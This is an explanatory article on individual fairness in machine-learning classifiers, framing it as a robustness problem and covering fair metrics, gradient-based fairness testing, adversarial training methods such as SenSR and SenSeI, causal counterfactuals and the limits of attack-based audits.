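# Robustness methods for fair classifiers and the limits of their guarantees

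## What does it mean to treat similar people alike, and why does it resemble robustness?

Individual fairness requires that a system that makes decisions about people treat similar people similarly. Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Banks use them to score loan applicants, employers to screen résumés, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A classifier learns the patterns in its training data, including past discrimination, so it can give a woman a worse score than a man with the same record.

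Sex, race and age are typical *sensitive attributes*, features that should not influence the decision. An obvious check is to change only the sensitive attribute on an application and see whether the decision changes. Since about 2019, researchers have run this check, and more demanding versions of it, with tools from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong. These tools also apply to fairness because the two problems have almost the same mathematical form.

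### The original definition

The modern definition comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). One of the paper's motivating cases was a credit card company. According to a newspaper report, a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by browsing history, location and shopping, and the company used the segment to decide which card to show. The worry was "steering", the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers.

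Their definition needs a distance d(x, y) between people, specific to the task at hand and small when x and y deserve similar treatment. It also needs a measure D of how far apart two people's prospects are. The classifier M may use chance: it gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. It is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

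Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, and D is the statistical distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Their chances of approval may then differ by at most 10 percentage points. A classifier without randomness approves each applicant with probability 0 or 1, so it would have to give the same decision to any two applicants closer than distance 1.

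A classifier that gives everyone identical odds always meets the condition, even if it is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a linear program to find the fair classifier with the smallest expected loss. They also note that their condition covers real individuals, not the potentially huge set of all possible encodings. Much of the later work on neural networks requires something far stronger, that the condition hold for every combination of feature values, whether or not such a person exists.

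Group fairness, the more common approach, compares averages across groups. Demographic parity asks for the same approval rate in each group, and equalized odds asks for the same rates of true and false positives (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*). These rates are easy to compute, but they can be equal even when particular people are treated badly. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the best ones.

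Conversely, an individually fair classifier may approve two groups at different rates. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap in approval rates equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the least average distance the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. When that distance is large, forcing equal rates means treating some similar people differently.

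### Thresholds, and the case where only the sensitive attribute changes

Work on neural networks mostly replaces the Lipschitz condition by a version with two thresholds. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), Benussi, Patane and colleagues call a network f individually fair if, for all inputs x and x′,

d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Here d is the *fair metric*, ε is the largest distance at which two people count as similar, and δ is the largest permitted difference in their outputs. The output is usually a class probability. A network whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two people satisfies this condition for every ε, with δ = Lε. Satisfying the condition for a single ε and δ does not guarantee such a bound, because the output can still jump by δ between two people who are almost identical.

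The best-studied special case lets only the sensitive attributes vary. Split an input into ordinary features x and sensitive attributes s. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, require that for all x and all values s₁ and s₂

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂).

This is *dependency fairness*, which other authors discuss as causal discrimination or individual discrimination. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) presents individual fairness as a generalisation of it. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "individual discriminatory instance" for an applicant for whom the equation fails, because the decision would have been the opposite if their sex, race or age had been different.

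For example, a hypothetical lender knows each applicant's income x, between 0 and 10, and a sensitive attribute s, which is 0 or 1. It approves the loan if x + 0.4s is at least 5, so applicants with s = 1 need an income of at least 4.6, while applicants with s = 0 need at least 5. Changing s therefore changes the decision only for incomes of at least 4.6 but below 5, a band 0.4 wide, or 4% of the income range.

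One way to measure this is by the share of the input space where changing the sensitive attribute does not change the decision. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) builds on this measure. For the toy lender, the share is 96%. It is calculated by volume, regardless of where applicants fall in the space, so it would still be 96% if half of all applicants earned between 4.6 and 5.

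The lender could reach 100% by deleting s from the formula, but that only rules out direct dependence on s. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, point out that other features can stand in for the sensitive attribute, and that models learn to use them after the attribute is removed. If applicants with s = 1 mostly live in certain postcodes, a bonus for those postcodes has much the same effect as the 0.4 did. The definition catches this only if its metric counts two people as similar even when their postcodes differ.

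### Fair metrics

The simplest fair metric is a weighted ℓp distance. It takes the difference between two people on each feature i, raises it to the power p, multiplies it by a weight θᵢ, adds everything up and takes the p-th root:

d(x, x′) = (Σ θᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ′|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Sensitive features get weight zero, so two people who differ only in sex are at distance 0. Features that correlate with a sensitive one, such as postcode, can get a low weight, so even a large difference in them adds little to the distance. For the toy lender, weight 1 on income and 0 on s gives d = |x − x′|. This is a pseudometric rather than a metric, because two different people can be at distance 0.

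A Mahalanobis distance also takes account of combinations of features. It has the form

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)),

where S is a positive semi-definite matrix, meaning that the quantity under the root is never negative. With a diagonal S this is a weighted ℓ2 distance. Entries off the diagonal allow a difference in working hours to count for less when a matching difference in occupation comes with it, which is useful if the two tend to vary together with sex.

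A special case ignores some directions altogether. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) starts from a set of "sensitive directions" in feature space, which an expert supplies or an algorithm learns from data, and projects them out before measuring distance. Suppose there are two features and the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8). Two people who differ by (3, 4) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, and so are two people who differ by (4, −3). After the projection, the first pair is at distance 0, because their difference lies exactly along the sensitive direction, while the second pair is still at distance 5.

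Benussi and colleagues also use metrics that pass each person's features through a neural network and measure the distance between the results. These metrics are more flexible but harder to interpret.

Two people who are close under a fair metric may still differ in some ways, and Yurochkin and colleagues prefer to call them *comparable*. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the metric and the public to debate it. Critics such as Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, doubt that anyone can choose it in a principled way.

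### Adversarial examples and local robustness

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed that one can fool an image classifier with little computation. For each pixel, they worked out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the network's error, and then changed the pixel slightly in that direction. The image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer, although a person could not see any difference. In the best-known example, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, the classifier labels a panda a "gibbon". Another network misclassified 89.4% of the images they altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

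*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial attack. Given an image x whose correct class is c, an attacker looks for a change η, no larger than ε, that makes the network assign x + η to a class other than c. The size of η is usually the largest change it makes to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is typically 8 steps on a scale of 255.

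A classifier is *locally robust* at x if no change to x of size ε or less alters its output. Its *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and at which it is locally robust. Researchers can't test every possible change, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly after all of them. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

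An ordinary network in the experiments of Salvatore and colleagues classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack. Defences have improved a great deal on that. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust model for this dataset in RobustBench, a public ranking, gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.28% under attack. But after more than a decade of work, the best defence on this small, much-studied benchmark still fails on about a quarter of images under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model.

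Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class spread out in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, so almost any picture is close to images that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class.

### The two definitions side by side

When the classifier's input is an applicant instead of an image, the attacker's small change to the pixels is replaced by a change to the applicant's sensitive attribute, or by a switch to a comparable person. Yurochkin and colleagues made this substitution explicit when they described fairness as robustness to "sensitive perturbations".

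They compare it to a correspondence study, an established way to detect discrimination by human employers. An investigator takes résumés from white applicants, replaces the names with ones more common among African Americans, and checks whether the edited résumés do worse. An adversarial attack automates the search for the edit that does the most damage.

| | Local robustness | Individual fairness |
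|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a test image | a person's record |
| Permitted change | any change of size ε or less, usually per pixel | any move of ε or less under the fair metric, including any change of a zero-weight sensitive attribute |
| Requirement | the class stays the same | the output moves by at most δ |
| Counterexample | an adversarial example | two comparable people with different outcomes |
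| Usual scope | around each test image | every similar pair in the input space |

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines "input-output robustness" as the requirement that inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other. Depending on the choice of distances, this requirement becomes adversarial robustness or individual fairness. Some differences between the two still affect what robustness tools can do for fairness.

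Robustness methods for images let every pixel change by up to the same small amount, whereas in fairness, the features that matter for the decision may change only slightly and the sensitive ones may change as much as the data allow. A method that works only for tiny changes may therefore fail when sex changes from 0 to 1, the largest change possible for that feature.

Unlike individual fairness, robust accuracy also depends on whether the answer is correct. A lender that wrongly refuses two comparable applicants has still treated them alike. Yurochkin and colleagues account for correctness in their variant of individual fairness by comparing the output for each comparable person with the true label of the original person.

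The most consequential difference between individual fairness and robustness is scope. An attack on an image starts from a known picture and varies only the altered copy. Benussi and colleagues stress that under individual fairness, both members of the pair can vary across the whole input space, so approximations that are accurate only near one known point no longer suffice.

A yes-or-no decision that depends on a continuous feature will treat some similar people differently. Suppose the toy lender drops s and approves whenever income is at least 5. With ε = 0.1, applicants with incomes of 4.95 and 5 count as similar, but only the second gets the loan, even though the decision uses no sensitive attribute. Such pairs always exist because, if a refused applicant's features are changed to match an approved applicant's in steps smaller than ε, the decision must flip at some step. Zhao and colleagues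 note that a positive tolerance on continuous features makes counterexamples inevitable, and they follow earlier work in counting only decisions the classifier makes with high confidence.

Another option is to compare scores instead of decisions. If the original lender outputs the score x + 0.4s, changing s moves the score by 0.4 and changing income by up to ε = 0.1 moves it by at most 0.1, so every similar pair in the input space satisfies the definition with δ = 0.5. The lender is then fair by its scores even though its decisions are still unfair. A guarantee about scores means little unless we know the cut-off and how large δ is relative to it.

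### Four claims that sound alike

Calling a classifier "individually fair" can mean several things, depending on which people the claim covers. Let X be the set of all possible inputs and x₁, …, xₙ the people in a test set. The violation at x, written v(x), is the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in X with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

- Fair at the test points: for all i and j, if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| ≤ δ.
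- Fair around each test point: for all i and for every x′ in X, if d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(xᵢ) − f(x′)| ≤ δ. In short, v(xᵢ) ≤ δ for every i.
- Fair on average over nearby distributions: for every distribution P within Wasserstein distance γ of the test data, the average of v(x) over P is at most δ.
- Fair for all similar pairs: for every x and every x′ in X, if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ. In short, v(x) ≤ δ for every x in X.

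*Pointwise fairness*, which many papers call local fairness, is the condition v(x) ≤ δ at one person x. *Global fairness* is the same condition at every x in X. *Distributional individual fairness* is a compromise between the two that uses the average over nearby distributions. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) compute guarantees for it in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*.

Global fairness implies all the other kinds, but Zhang and Sun note that fairness around given inputs does not imply global fairness. Gupta and colleagues prove that a finite record of observed decisions with no violations does not show that a classifier is globally fair either.

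The toy lender shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose the lender uses the original rule with its yes-or-no decisions, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, and the test set is five applicants with incomes of 1.2, 3.8, 4.4, 5.3 and 7.9. No two of these incomes are within 0.1 of each other, so the lender is fair at the test points simply because there are no similar applicants to compare.

It is also fair around each of the five applicants, and changing s for any of them does not change the decision. People comparable to the applicant with an income of 4.4 have incomes up to 4.5, which is below the 4.6 at which s begins to matter. The applicant with an income of 5.3 is safely above the band where s matters.

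The average over nearby distributions is more sensitive. Raising one applicant's income from 4.4 to 4.5 shifts the data by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.02, since one person in five moves by 0.1. At 4.5 that applicant doesn't get a loan, while a comparable applicant with an income of 4.6 and s = 1 gets one, so the average violation rises from 0 to 0.2.

Global fairness fails because an applicant with an income of 4.8 gets the loan if s is 1 but not if s is 0. The test set contains nobody with an income between 4.4 and 5.3.

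## How do adversarial attacks find discrimination, and how does training against them reduce it?

An adversarial attack on fairness starts from one person and searches for a comparable person whom the classifier treats differently. Checking every possible record is impractical because the eight datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025), for example, allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ records each. Most attacks therefore guide the search with the gradient, a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives how fast the network's error grows as that feature increases. Standard software computes it in a single backward pass through the network.

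### Gradient searches as audits

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used to fool image classifiers, changes every feature once, by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Doherty, Wicker and colleagues, 2023) turns both into fairness attacks, Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD, by adapting their steps to the fair metric. Under a weighted metric, feature i changes by ε/√θᵢ, where θᵢ is its weight. With ε = 0.1, a feature with weight 1 changes by 0.1 and a feature with weight 0.01 changes by 1, so the attack makes its largest changes to the features that should matter least.

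To assess the whole input space, researchers attack randomly drawn inputs and report the largest difference in output they find. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 draws are enough to estimate the share of inputs at which the attack finds no difference above the threshold δ, to within 1 percentage point and with 99% confidence. Even if the attack finds no such difference at any of the drawn inputs, it could still find one at up to 1% of all inputs.

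Doherty and colleagues used these attacks to compare ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, which average the predictions of many possible settings of the weights. They trained both kinds on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and on a newer census dataset. The Bayesian networks had smaller violations in most configurations. With the most accurate Bayesian method, averaging over 50 settings instead of one halved the violation. The researchers suggest that the violations were smaller because Bayesian training and averaging shrink the gradients. But an attack that follows gradients may also work less well when they are small, so the comparison can't fully show whether the Bayesian networks are fairer or just harder to attack.

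*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents ADF, a method that looks for violations of dependency fairness. ADF first tries every other value of the sensitive attribute on a real record x. If the decision never changes, it keeps the version x′ whose output differs most from that of x. It then edits the other features of both records in the same way, so that the two still differ only in the sensitive attribute. To choose the edits, it computes the gradient at each record, picks the features on which the two gradients have the same sign, and moves each of those features by one unit in that direction. It then checks the decisions again, repeating the process for up to ten rounds.

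A second phase searches for more cases near each one found. In this phase, ADF mostly changes the features that least influence the output, because the two decisions are then likely to stay different.

In the paper's example from the Adult dataset, the network at first makes the same prediction for a man and an otherwise identical woman. After one round of edits, which include raising weekly hours from 40 to 41, the two predictions differ. The second phase returns the hours to 40, and the predictions still differ. The first round of edits also changes the native country. The gradient lowers its code from 100, which means "missing", to 99, which is invalid, so the program replaces it with 39, the highest code for a real country. People constructed like this may not resemble anyone who would apply. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism of gradient-based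 testing in general.

For sex in the Adult data, ADF generated 259,227 distinct records, of which 47,644 were discriminatory. AEQUITAS, an earlier method that relies on random changes, found 2,930 among 32,148. These counts reflect how well each method searches and are a poor measure of how common discrimination is. About 18% of ADF's records were discriminatory, compared with only 3.14% of records drawn at random.

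Zhang and colleagues then added 5% of the generated discriminatory records to the training data and retrained the network. In the Adult dataset, the share of discriminatory records in a random sample fell from 3.14% to 1.65% for sex and from 10.88% to 2.26% for age. In a German credit dataset, it fell from 27.93% to 12.05% for age. Across six tests, the share fell by an average of 57.2% but never reached zero.

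Castiglione and colleagues' test, fAux, does not require constructing a second person. It trains an auxiliary network to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features, and compares that network's gradient with the gradient of the classifier under test. If both are large and point the same way, the changes that make a person look more like a member of another group also change the prediction. One version scales both gradients to length 1 and takes their dot product. Suppose the features are income and postcode, and only postcode predicts the group, so the scaled auxiliary gradient is (0, 1). A classifier with gradient (1, 0) scores 0, and one with gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8.

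On eight synthetic datasets with planted bias, this version of fAux had an average precision between 0.815 and 1.000, where 1 means it ranked every biased case above every unbiased one. An attack that searches for comparable people under a fair metric scored between 0.400 and 0.820. The comparison favours fAux because the planted bias worked through features that depend on the sensitive attribute, which is what fAux measures. When the planted bias was weak, fAux did little better than guessing.

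### Auditing a whole dataset

The attacks above work on one person or one pair at a time. Sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR), a method from Yurochkin and colleagues, instead lets an auditor shift a whole dataset, then trains the classifier against that auditor.

The auditor starts with n people, each with features xᵢ and a correct label yᵢ. Moving a person from x to x′ costs d(x, x′)², where d is the fair metric, and changing the label costs infinitely much. With these costs in place of plain distances, the Wasserstein distance between two datasets becomes the fair Wasserstein distance W. It is small when the second dataset consists of people comparable to those in the first. The auditor looks for the distribution P that maximises

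E_P[ℓ(x, y)], subject to W(P, Pₙ) ≤ γ,

where Pₙ is the original dataset and ℓ is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier's output is far from the correct label. The budget γ applies to the average. With 100 people and γ = 0.01, the auditor can move everyone by 0.1 or a single person by 1.

A search over all nearby distributions looks hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent form, its dual:

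min over λ ≥ 0 of λγ + (1/n) Σᵢ maxₓ′ [ℓ(x′, yᵢ) − λd(xᵢ, x′)²].

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving from one person to another. Once λ is fixed, the auditor can treat each person xᵢ separately and look for the comparable person x′ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. Yurochkin and colleagues call the function that takes each xᵢ to this x′ the *unfair map*. It shows where the classifier does badly, and it can produce examples of kinds of people who are not in the audit data.

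SenSR trains a network by repeating three updates on small random batches:

1. For each person in the batch, search by gradient for the x* that maximises ℓ(x*, y) − λd(x, x*)².
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ − α(γ − c)), where c is the average cost of the moves in the batch and α is a step size. The price rises if the moves cost more than the budget and falls if they cost less.
3. Change the network's weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss at the points x*, with the original labels.

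This is adversarial training, except that the permitted changes come from a fair metric and share one budget.

### One training step by hand

For example, suppose a logistic model with two features approves a loan with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The feature x₁ is standardised income, and the sensitive attribute x₂ is 1 or −1, though the search may pass through values in between. Let w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = 0 and λ = 1, and let the fair metric ignore x₂, so that the penalty for a move is only the squared change in income.

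An applicant with x = (1, 1) deserves the loan. The model computes z = 2 and p = 0.88, so the loss, −ln p, is 0.13.

The search objective does not penalize changes to x₂, and the loss rises as x₂ falls, so the search takes x₂ all the way to −1. At that point z = 0, p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The derivative of the objective with respect to income is −(1 − p)w₁ − 2λ(x₁* − x₁), which is −0.5 here, so a step of size 0.5 lowers income from 1 to 0.75. Further steps settle at about 0.71, where a further cut in income would add more to the penalty than to the loss. The unfair map has taken (1, 1) to about (0.71, −1), where p is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85.

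The squared distance of the move is 0.29², or about 0.08. This exceeds the budget of 0.05, so with α = 1, the penalty weight λ rises from 1 to 1.03.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)x*, which is about (−0.41, 0.57). With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 1.04 and w₂ falls to 0.94, so the model relies more on income and less on the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training would have used the original point (1, 1) and raised both weights to 1.01, slightly increasing the model's reliance on the sensitive attribute.

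### What the theory proves

Yurochkin and colleagues measure unfairness as the gap between the worst average loss that the auditor can reach within the budget and the ordinary average loss. They prove that if the class of models contains one whose worst-case average loss on the population is at most B, then the model that solves SenSR's training problem has a gap of at most B + 2Δ on the population. They also prove that, for any model in the class, the gap on the training data is within 2Δ of the gap on the population. A practitioner could therefore compute the gap on the training data after training and use it as a certificate.

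The error Δ has several terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the dataset grows, and one that does not:

LκD²/√γ.

Here D is the largest fair distance between two people, L limits how fast the loss can change with fair distance, and κ measures how far the metric in use is from the correct one, as a share of D². More data doesn't reduce the effect of an error in the metric, and a smaller budget increases it. In the paper's income experiment, the budget γ is 0.001, so 1/√γ is about 32, and a 1% error in the metric adds 0.32LD² to Δ.

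The paper stresses that the guarantee concerns averages. A gap of 0.01 could mean that everyone's loss can rise by 0.01, or that it can rise by 1 for one person in a hundred. The guarantee is also uninformative if no model in the class is both fair and accurate, because B is then large.

The propositions assume that, for every model in the class, the losses on two people with the same label differ by at most L times their fair distance. If the metric ignores sex, every model must have the same loss on a man and a woman with otherwise identical records. A class that contains unfair models violates this assumption. The propositions can cover such a class only if the metric gives the sensitive directions a small positive weight, but the metrics in the paper's experiments give them none.

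### Results on names and incomes

The first experiment classifies words as positive or negative. Each input is a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers that represents the word's meaning and is learned from large collections of text. People's names should not affect sentiment, so the fair metric sets the distance between any two names to 0. SenSR learned the sensitive directions from about 11,000 popular baby names in New York City. The test used 94 names typical of white or African-American people, only 32 of which were on the New York list.

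An ordinary network classified 95% of test words correctly, but its average score for the white names was 7.01 higher than for the African-American names. SenSR reduced this race gap to 0.30 and the gap between male and female names from 5.59 to 0.19, and it classified 94% of test words correctly. Projecting out the same directions before training left a race gap of 1.00 and a gender gap of 1.99. Adversarial training with ordinary Euclidean distance left gaps of 3.88 and 1.42, so most of the improvement depended on the fair metric.

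Another test compared "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food". The difference was 4.10 for the ordinary network and 0.23 for SenSR. When Yurochkin and colleagues used the 94 test names themselves as SenSR's sensitive directions, the race gap fell further, to 0.11, but the food gap rose to 1.11. The network was now fairer on the names it had seen but less fair elsewhere, which the paper describes as overfitting.

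The second experiment used 45,222 people from the Adult dataset. The metric gave no weight to differences in sex, race or the combination of other features that best predicts sex. Yurochkin and colleagues edited each test record and counted how often the decision stayed the same. Because only a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000, they reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners.

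| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same decision as husband or wife | Same decision for all four combinations of sex and race | Gap in true positive rates between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Sensitive directions projected out | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |

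Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. It narrowed the gap between the sexes but made individual decisions less consistent than ordinary training did. With projection, changing sex or race never altered a decision, because the network no longer received them, but changing "husband" to "wife" still altered 13.2% of decisions. With SenSR, that change altered 6.6% of decisions, but balanced accuracy fell by 4 percentage points.

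### Penalising changes in the output

SenSR measures outputs against correct labels, so it mixes fairness with accuracy. If a network gives a creditworthy applicant and everyone comparable to her an approval probability of 0.3, it treats them equally, but each still has a loss of 1.2.

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, separate the two. Their method, SenSeI, minimises

average loss + ρR,

where R is the largest average change in output that an auditor can cause by moving people, if the average fair distance of the moves is at most the budget. The number ρ sets how much fairness counts. R does not involve the labels, so it is 0 for the applicant above.

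The training procedure is almost the same as for SenSR. R also has a dual with a multiplier λ, but the inner search maximises D(f(x), f(x′)) − λd(x, x′), where D is the distance between outputs. The weight update reduces the loss at the original person x plus ρ times the distance between the outputs for x and for the person x′ found by the search.

Yurochkin and Sun call a bound on R "distributional individual fairness", a name that Wicker and colleagues later used for a bound over shifted distributions. A bound on R limits how many people can face a large violation. If R is at most 0.02 for a budget of ε, then at most 10% of the population can have a violation of 0.2 or more within distance ε, but the bound doesn't show who those people are.

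On the Adult dataset, SenSeI raised the agreement of predictions between husband and wife to 94.5% and narrowed the gap between the sexes to 0.043. Agreement across sex and race was 96.3%, slightly below SenSR's, and balanced accuracy fell to 76.8%.

The paper also tests classifiers of toxic online comments, which tend to react to words such as "gay" or "muslim". Yurochkin and Sun created 50 versions of each test comment by swapping in different identity terms, a random 25 of which they had used in training. An ordinary network classified all 50 versions the same way for 62.1% of comments, compared with 72.9% for SenSR and 77.3% for SenSeI. A simpler method, which penalises the difference between a comment and one random swap, reached 76.3%. SenSeI's lead over this method is well within the reported margins of about 4 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that a worst-case search beats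 random swaps. Even with SenSeI, the classification of more than a fifth of comments depended on the identity term.

In predicting occupations from short biographies, all three methods raised consistency under pronoun swaps from 94.2% to about 97.5%, without a clear loss of accuracy. Improving fairness may reduce accuracy only slightly when sex is a poor predictor of the correct answer.

### Counterfactual twins

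Changing only the sex on a record ignores other features that sex may have affected, such as the person's occupation or pay. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) accounts for these effects with a structural causal model. Such a model has an equation for each feature, which calculates the feature's value from its causes and a remainder specific to the person. To find someone's *counterfactual twin*, the method computes the remainders from their record, changes the sensitive attribute, and runs the equations again with the same remainders.

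Suppose pay discrimination adds 0.5 to the income of people with s = 1, so that income = u + 0.5s. A person with s = 1 and an income of 5.2 has u = 4.7, so their twin with s = 0 earns 4.7. A lender that ignores s and approves incomes of at least 5 would lend to this person but not to the twin.

This approach treats a person's twins, and everyone within a small distance of a twin, as comparable to that person. Ehyaei and colleagues first tried standard adversarial training on this set. It did not help on the Adult dataset, where 23% of people had a comparable person with a different decision, compared with 21% after ordinary training. Their second method, CAPIFY, adds a penalty for the loss at the twin where it is highest and for sharp or uneven changes in the loss near each person. It lowered the share to 7%, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending,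 the share fell from 21% to 6% and accuracy from 68% to 63%.

These results depend on the causal model, which the method assumes is correct. If pay discrimination in the example actually added 1 instead of the model's 0.5, the search would start from the wrong twin. Ehyaei and colleagues also acknowledge that adding a penalty does not theoretically guarantee that the trained classifier is fair.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) combines this line of work with SenSR's approach and trains on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball defined using a causal model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that training methods still rely on such substitutes because enforcing fairness directly for every pair of similar people is generally intractable. Zhang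 and Sun instead start training from a network that is already provably fair.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst violation. Every person x′ that it finds within ε of x is a real example, so |f(x) − f(x′)| can't exceed the true violation v(x). This difference can be much smaller than v(x), because a gradient gives only the direction in which the output changes nearby.

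A network with a single ReLU unit, which replaces negative values by zero, is enough to show this. Let t be the change in one feature, let comparable people have t between −1 and 1, and let the output be

f(t) = 0.3 + 0.1t + 1.2·max(0, −t − 0.5).

The person under test has t = 0 and an output of 0.3. A search for a higher output follows the slope to t = 1 and reaches 0.4. A search for a lower output moves the other way and stops at t = −0.5, where the output is 0.25 and begins to rise again. The largest difference found is 0.1, but the output at t = −1 is 0.8, so the true violation is 0.5. Restarting the search from random points would soon find this violation, but with dozens of features and thousands of units, there are far more places where a search can miss one.

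Training against such a search has the same weakness. SenSR's dual is exact only if the inner search finds the true maximum for each person, which gradient steps on a neural network can't guarantee. When they miss the maximum, SenSR underestimates both the training loss and the gap meant to serve as a certificate. For this reason, Benussi and colleagues replace the gradient search with bounds from a mixed-integer program.

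ADF sometimes runs into vanishing gradients, which give its search little direction. Later methods tried to work around them or to do without exact gradients. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradient from the outputs for slightly different inputs, so it needs no access to the network's internals. It found about as many discriminatory records as the best method with full access, and significantly more than ADF. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) applies concolic testing to fairness. This technique runs a program on one input, records the conditions that determined its path, and uses a solver to find an input that breaks one of them.

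Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, improves existing searches for discrimination. It estimates from the training data which ordinary feature the sensitive attribute affects most, then varies the two together. In the Adult dataset, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status. CausalFT improved six test generators in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons and found up to 420 more discriminatory records. The gain comes partly from a looser definition of discrimination, which allows a pair of records to differ in the chosen ordinary feature as well as the sensitive one, so some of the extra cases may reflect a legitimate difference.

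Searches can also look for the most severe cases. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) groups the scores that one person would get with each combination of sensitive attributes, and uses gradients to find people whose scores form as many distinct groups as possible. *FairLint-DL* (2026) builds a similar two-phase search into a programming environment. It trains its own small network of about 4,000 parameters on the developer's data and searches that network, so a violation it finds may not occur in the system the developer will use.

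*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact solver to find starting points and a random search to explore around them. On a network trained on Adult with 90 combinations of sensitive attributes, the solver found an average of 18.6 starting points per run, compared with 0.6 for an earlier verifier. The search then found 2,245 discriminatory cases. In the worst cases, changing only a person's sensitive attributes split their scores into 19 distinct groups. Fewer than four cases per run were this severe, so a short search could easily miss them.

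Akash and colleagues adapt a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to describe the limits of such methods: "testing can show the presence of discrimination, but never its absence". After they used the discriminatory cases to repair the network, the same procedure still found about 770 such cases.

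## What can be proved about a single test point?

Failing to find a comparable person who gets a different decision doesn't prove that none exists. A proof must cover everyone comparable to the applicant at once. Verifiers do this by treating these people as a region of the input space and computing bounds on the classifier's output that hold throughout the region.

For example, suppose an applicant to the toy lender has an income of 4.4. Comparable people have scores x + 0.4s between 4.3 and 4.9. These are all below the cut-off of 5, so this calculation is a certificate of pointwise fairness for the applicant. If the applicant's income is 4.7 instead, comparable people's scores range from 4.6 to 5.2. This range includes scores on both sides of the cut-off, so the applicant gets no certificate.

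A robustness verifier bounds the classifier's output over all images within ε of a photograph. Replacing that region with the set of people comparable to x turns the robustness certificate into a fairness certificate. If the output stays between l and u on this set, the violation v(x) is at most the larger of u − f(x) and f(x) − l. An attack gives a lower bound on v(x), so the two bounds together bracket the true value.

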